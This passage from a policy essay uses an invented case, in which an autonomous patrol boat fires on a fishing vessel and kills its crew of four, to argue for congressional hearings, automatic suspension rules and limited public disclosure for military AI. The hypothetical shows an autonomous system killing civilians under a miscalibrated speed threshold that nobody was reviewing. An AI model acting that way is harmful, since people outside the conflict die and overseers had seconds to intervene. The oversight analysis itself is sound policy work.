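Suppose again that the craft is a fishing vessel and its crew of four die. The autonomous boat fires at 2:14 a.m., saves its last hour of sensor data and sends a short record ashore. All ten autonomous boats then stop firing at craft that may have people aboard. By 8 a.m. the committees know that an autonomous boat fired, that people may be dead and that this restriction is in place.

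In this invented case, investigators replay the data in the first week and find that the vessel was moving at 15.4 meters per second, just over the limit of 15 below which the boat would have held fire. The boat had broadcast its warning on a channel that local fishermen don't use. According to the change records, a contractor's engineer took the limit from trials off California, and the fleet commander approved it with one signature that also covered 60 other settings. Nine seconds passed between the boat's alert and its shot. The satellite link took two seconds each way, so the officer ashore had five seconds to respond, with no video on the screen.

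The near misses are the most important evidence. In the previous eighteen days, eleven other craft had met every test except one, and most were fishing boats racing toward a shoal. The autonomous boats had sent those records ashore every morning, but nobody had the job of reading them.

A month after the shot, the committees hold a closed hearing. They need to question the engineer, the fleet commander and whoever decided that the boats could skip senior review, as well as the officer ashore, who had the least chance to prevent the deaths. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting and about protecting civilians. The committees would need to cover both subjects, and also ask who accepted the risk of starting a conflict and whether that person had the authority to do so. A public session could then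 cover the deaths, the cause and the planned changes without revealing the boats' exact limits.

The committees would learn less if a trained model had classified the vessel. Investigators might find that a smaller wake would have prevented the shot, but no witness could explain why the model associated that wake with an attack. The committees would then do better to ask why someone approved a model for this task without being able to explain its choices, and what error rate that person had accepted.

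### Reports that trigger nothing

In this example the boats went on hold after the first shot, but none of the reporting duties above requires that. The Pentagon could notify Congress on time and leave the same software running. Suppose the software wrongly attacks one innocent craft in 9,000, which is consistent with one mistake after eighteen days at 500 craft a day. The chance of another wrongful attack is about 11 percent before the 48-hour notice is due, and about 81 percent before a hearing 30 days after the first attack.

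The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of keeping an automated system in use after a fatal failure. After the first crash, in October 2018, American regulators issued new instructions to pilots but let the planes keep flying. They grounded the fleet only after a second crash involving the same flight control software killed 157 people in March 2019.

Deeks suggests that Congress could cut off money for a system that makes serious mistakes until the military fixes it. That would be a strong response, but each cutoff would require a new law, which the president could veto. Congress could instead make the suspension automatic, as line 4 of the patrol clause would. A broader version would suspend every boat with the same software after any unapproved shot at a craft with people aboard. The secretary of defense could lift the suspension only by signing a finding that identified the cause and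 the remedy.

An officer who wanted to avoid an automatic suspension might claim to have approved the shot, so the suspension should depend on the boat's log rather than the officer's report. A secretary might restore the authority the same afternoon. Congress could prevent this by setting a minimum suspension of seven days or requiring an independent report first. A rival could also provoke a mistaken shot to disarm the patrol, so the suspension should leave missile defense working.

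### What rivals could learn

The military has good reason to keep some of this secret. If a rival learned that the boats fire at craft moving faster than 15 meters per second, it could attack at 14. But the committees can read the limits in a classified report, while the public mainly needs to know what happened and what the Navy changed. Patel notes that the government has released edited versions of secret surveillance court opinions, which suggests that it can often disclose more than it first says it can.

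Competition with China may be a bigger obstacle. Rozenshtein asked Deeks whether Congress would ever restrain military AI when both parties think the country is in a race, even if a system occasionally bombed a village by accident. Deeks conceded that it might not. She thinks cautious allies could apply some pressure, because the United States needs their cooperation and they can sometimes learn what it keeps secret. She also thinks careful testing could be an advantage, since foreign buyers may prefer American systems they can trust to less well-tested Chinese ones.

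Suspending the boats could still weaken deterrence if a rival believed that nobody would defend the strait in the meantime. The Navy could prevent that by sending a crewed destroyer in the boats' place. Its captain could fire in self-defense without waiting for the review, and could be asked afterwards to explain the decision to fire.
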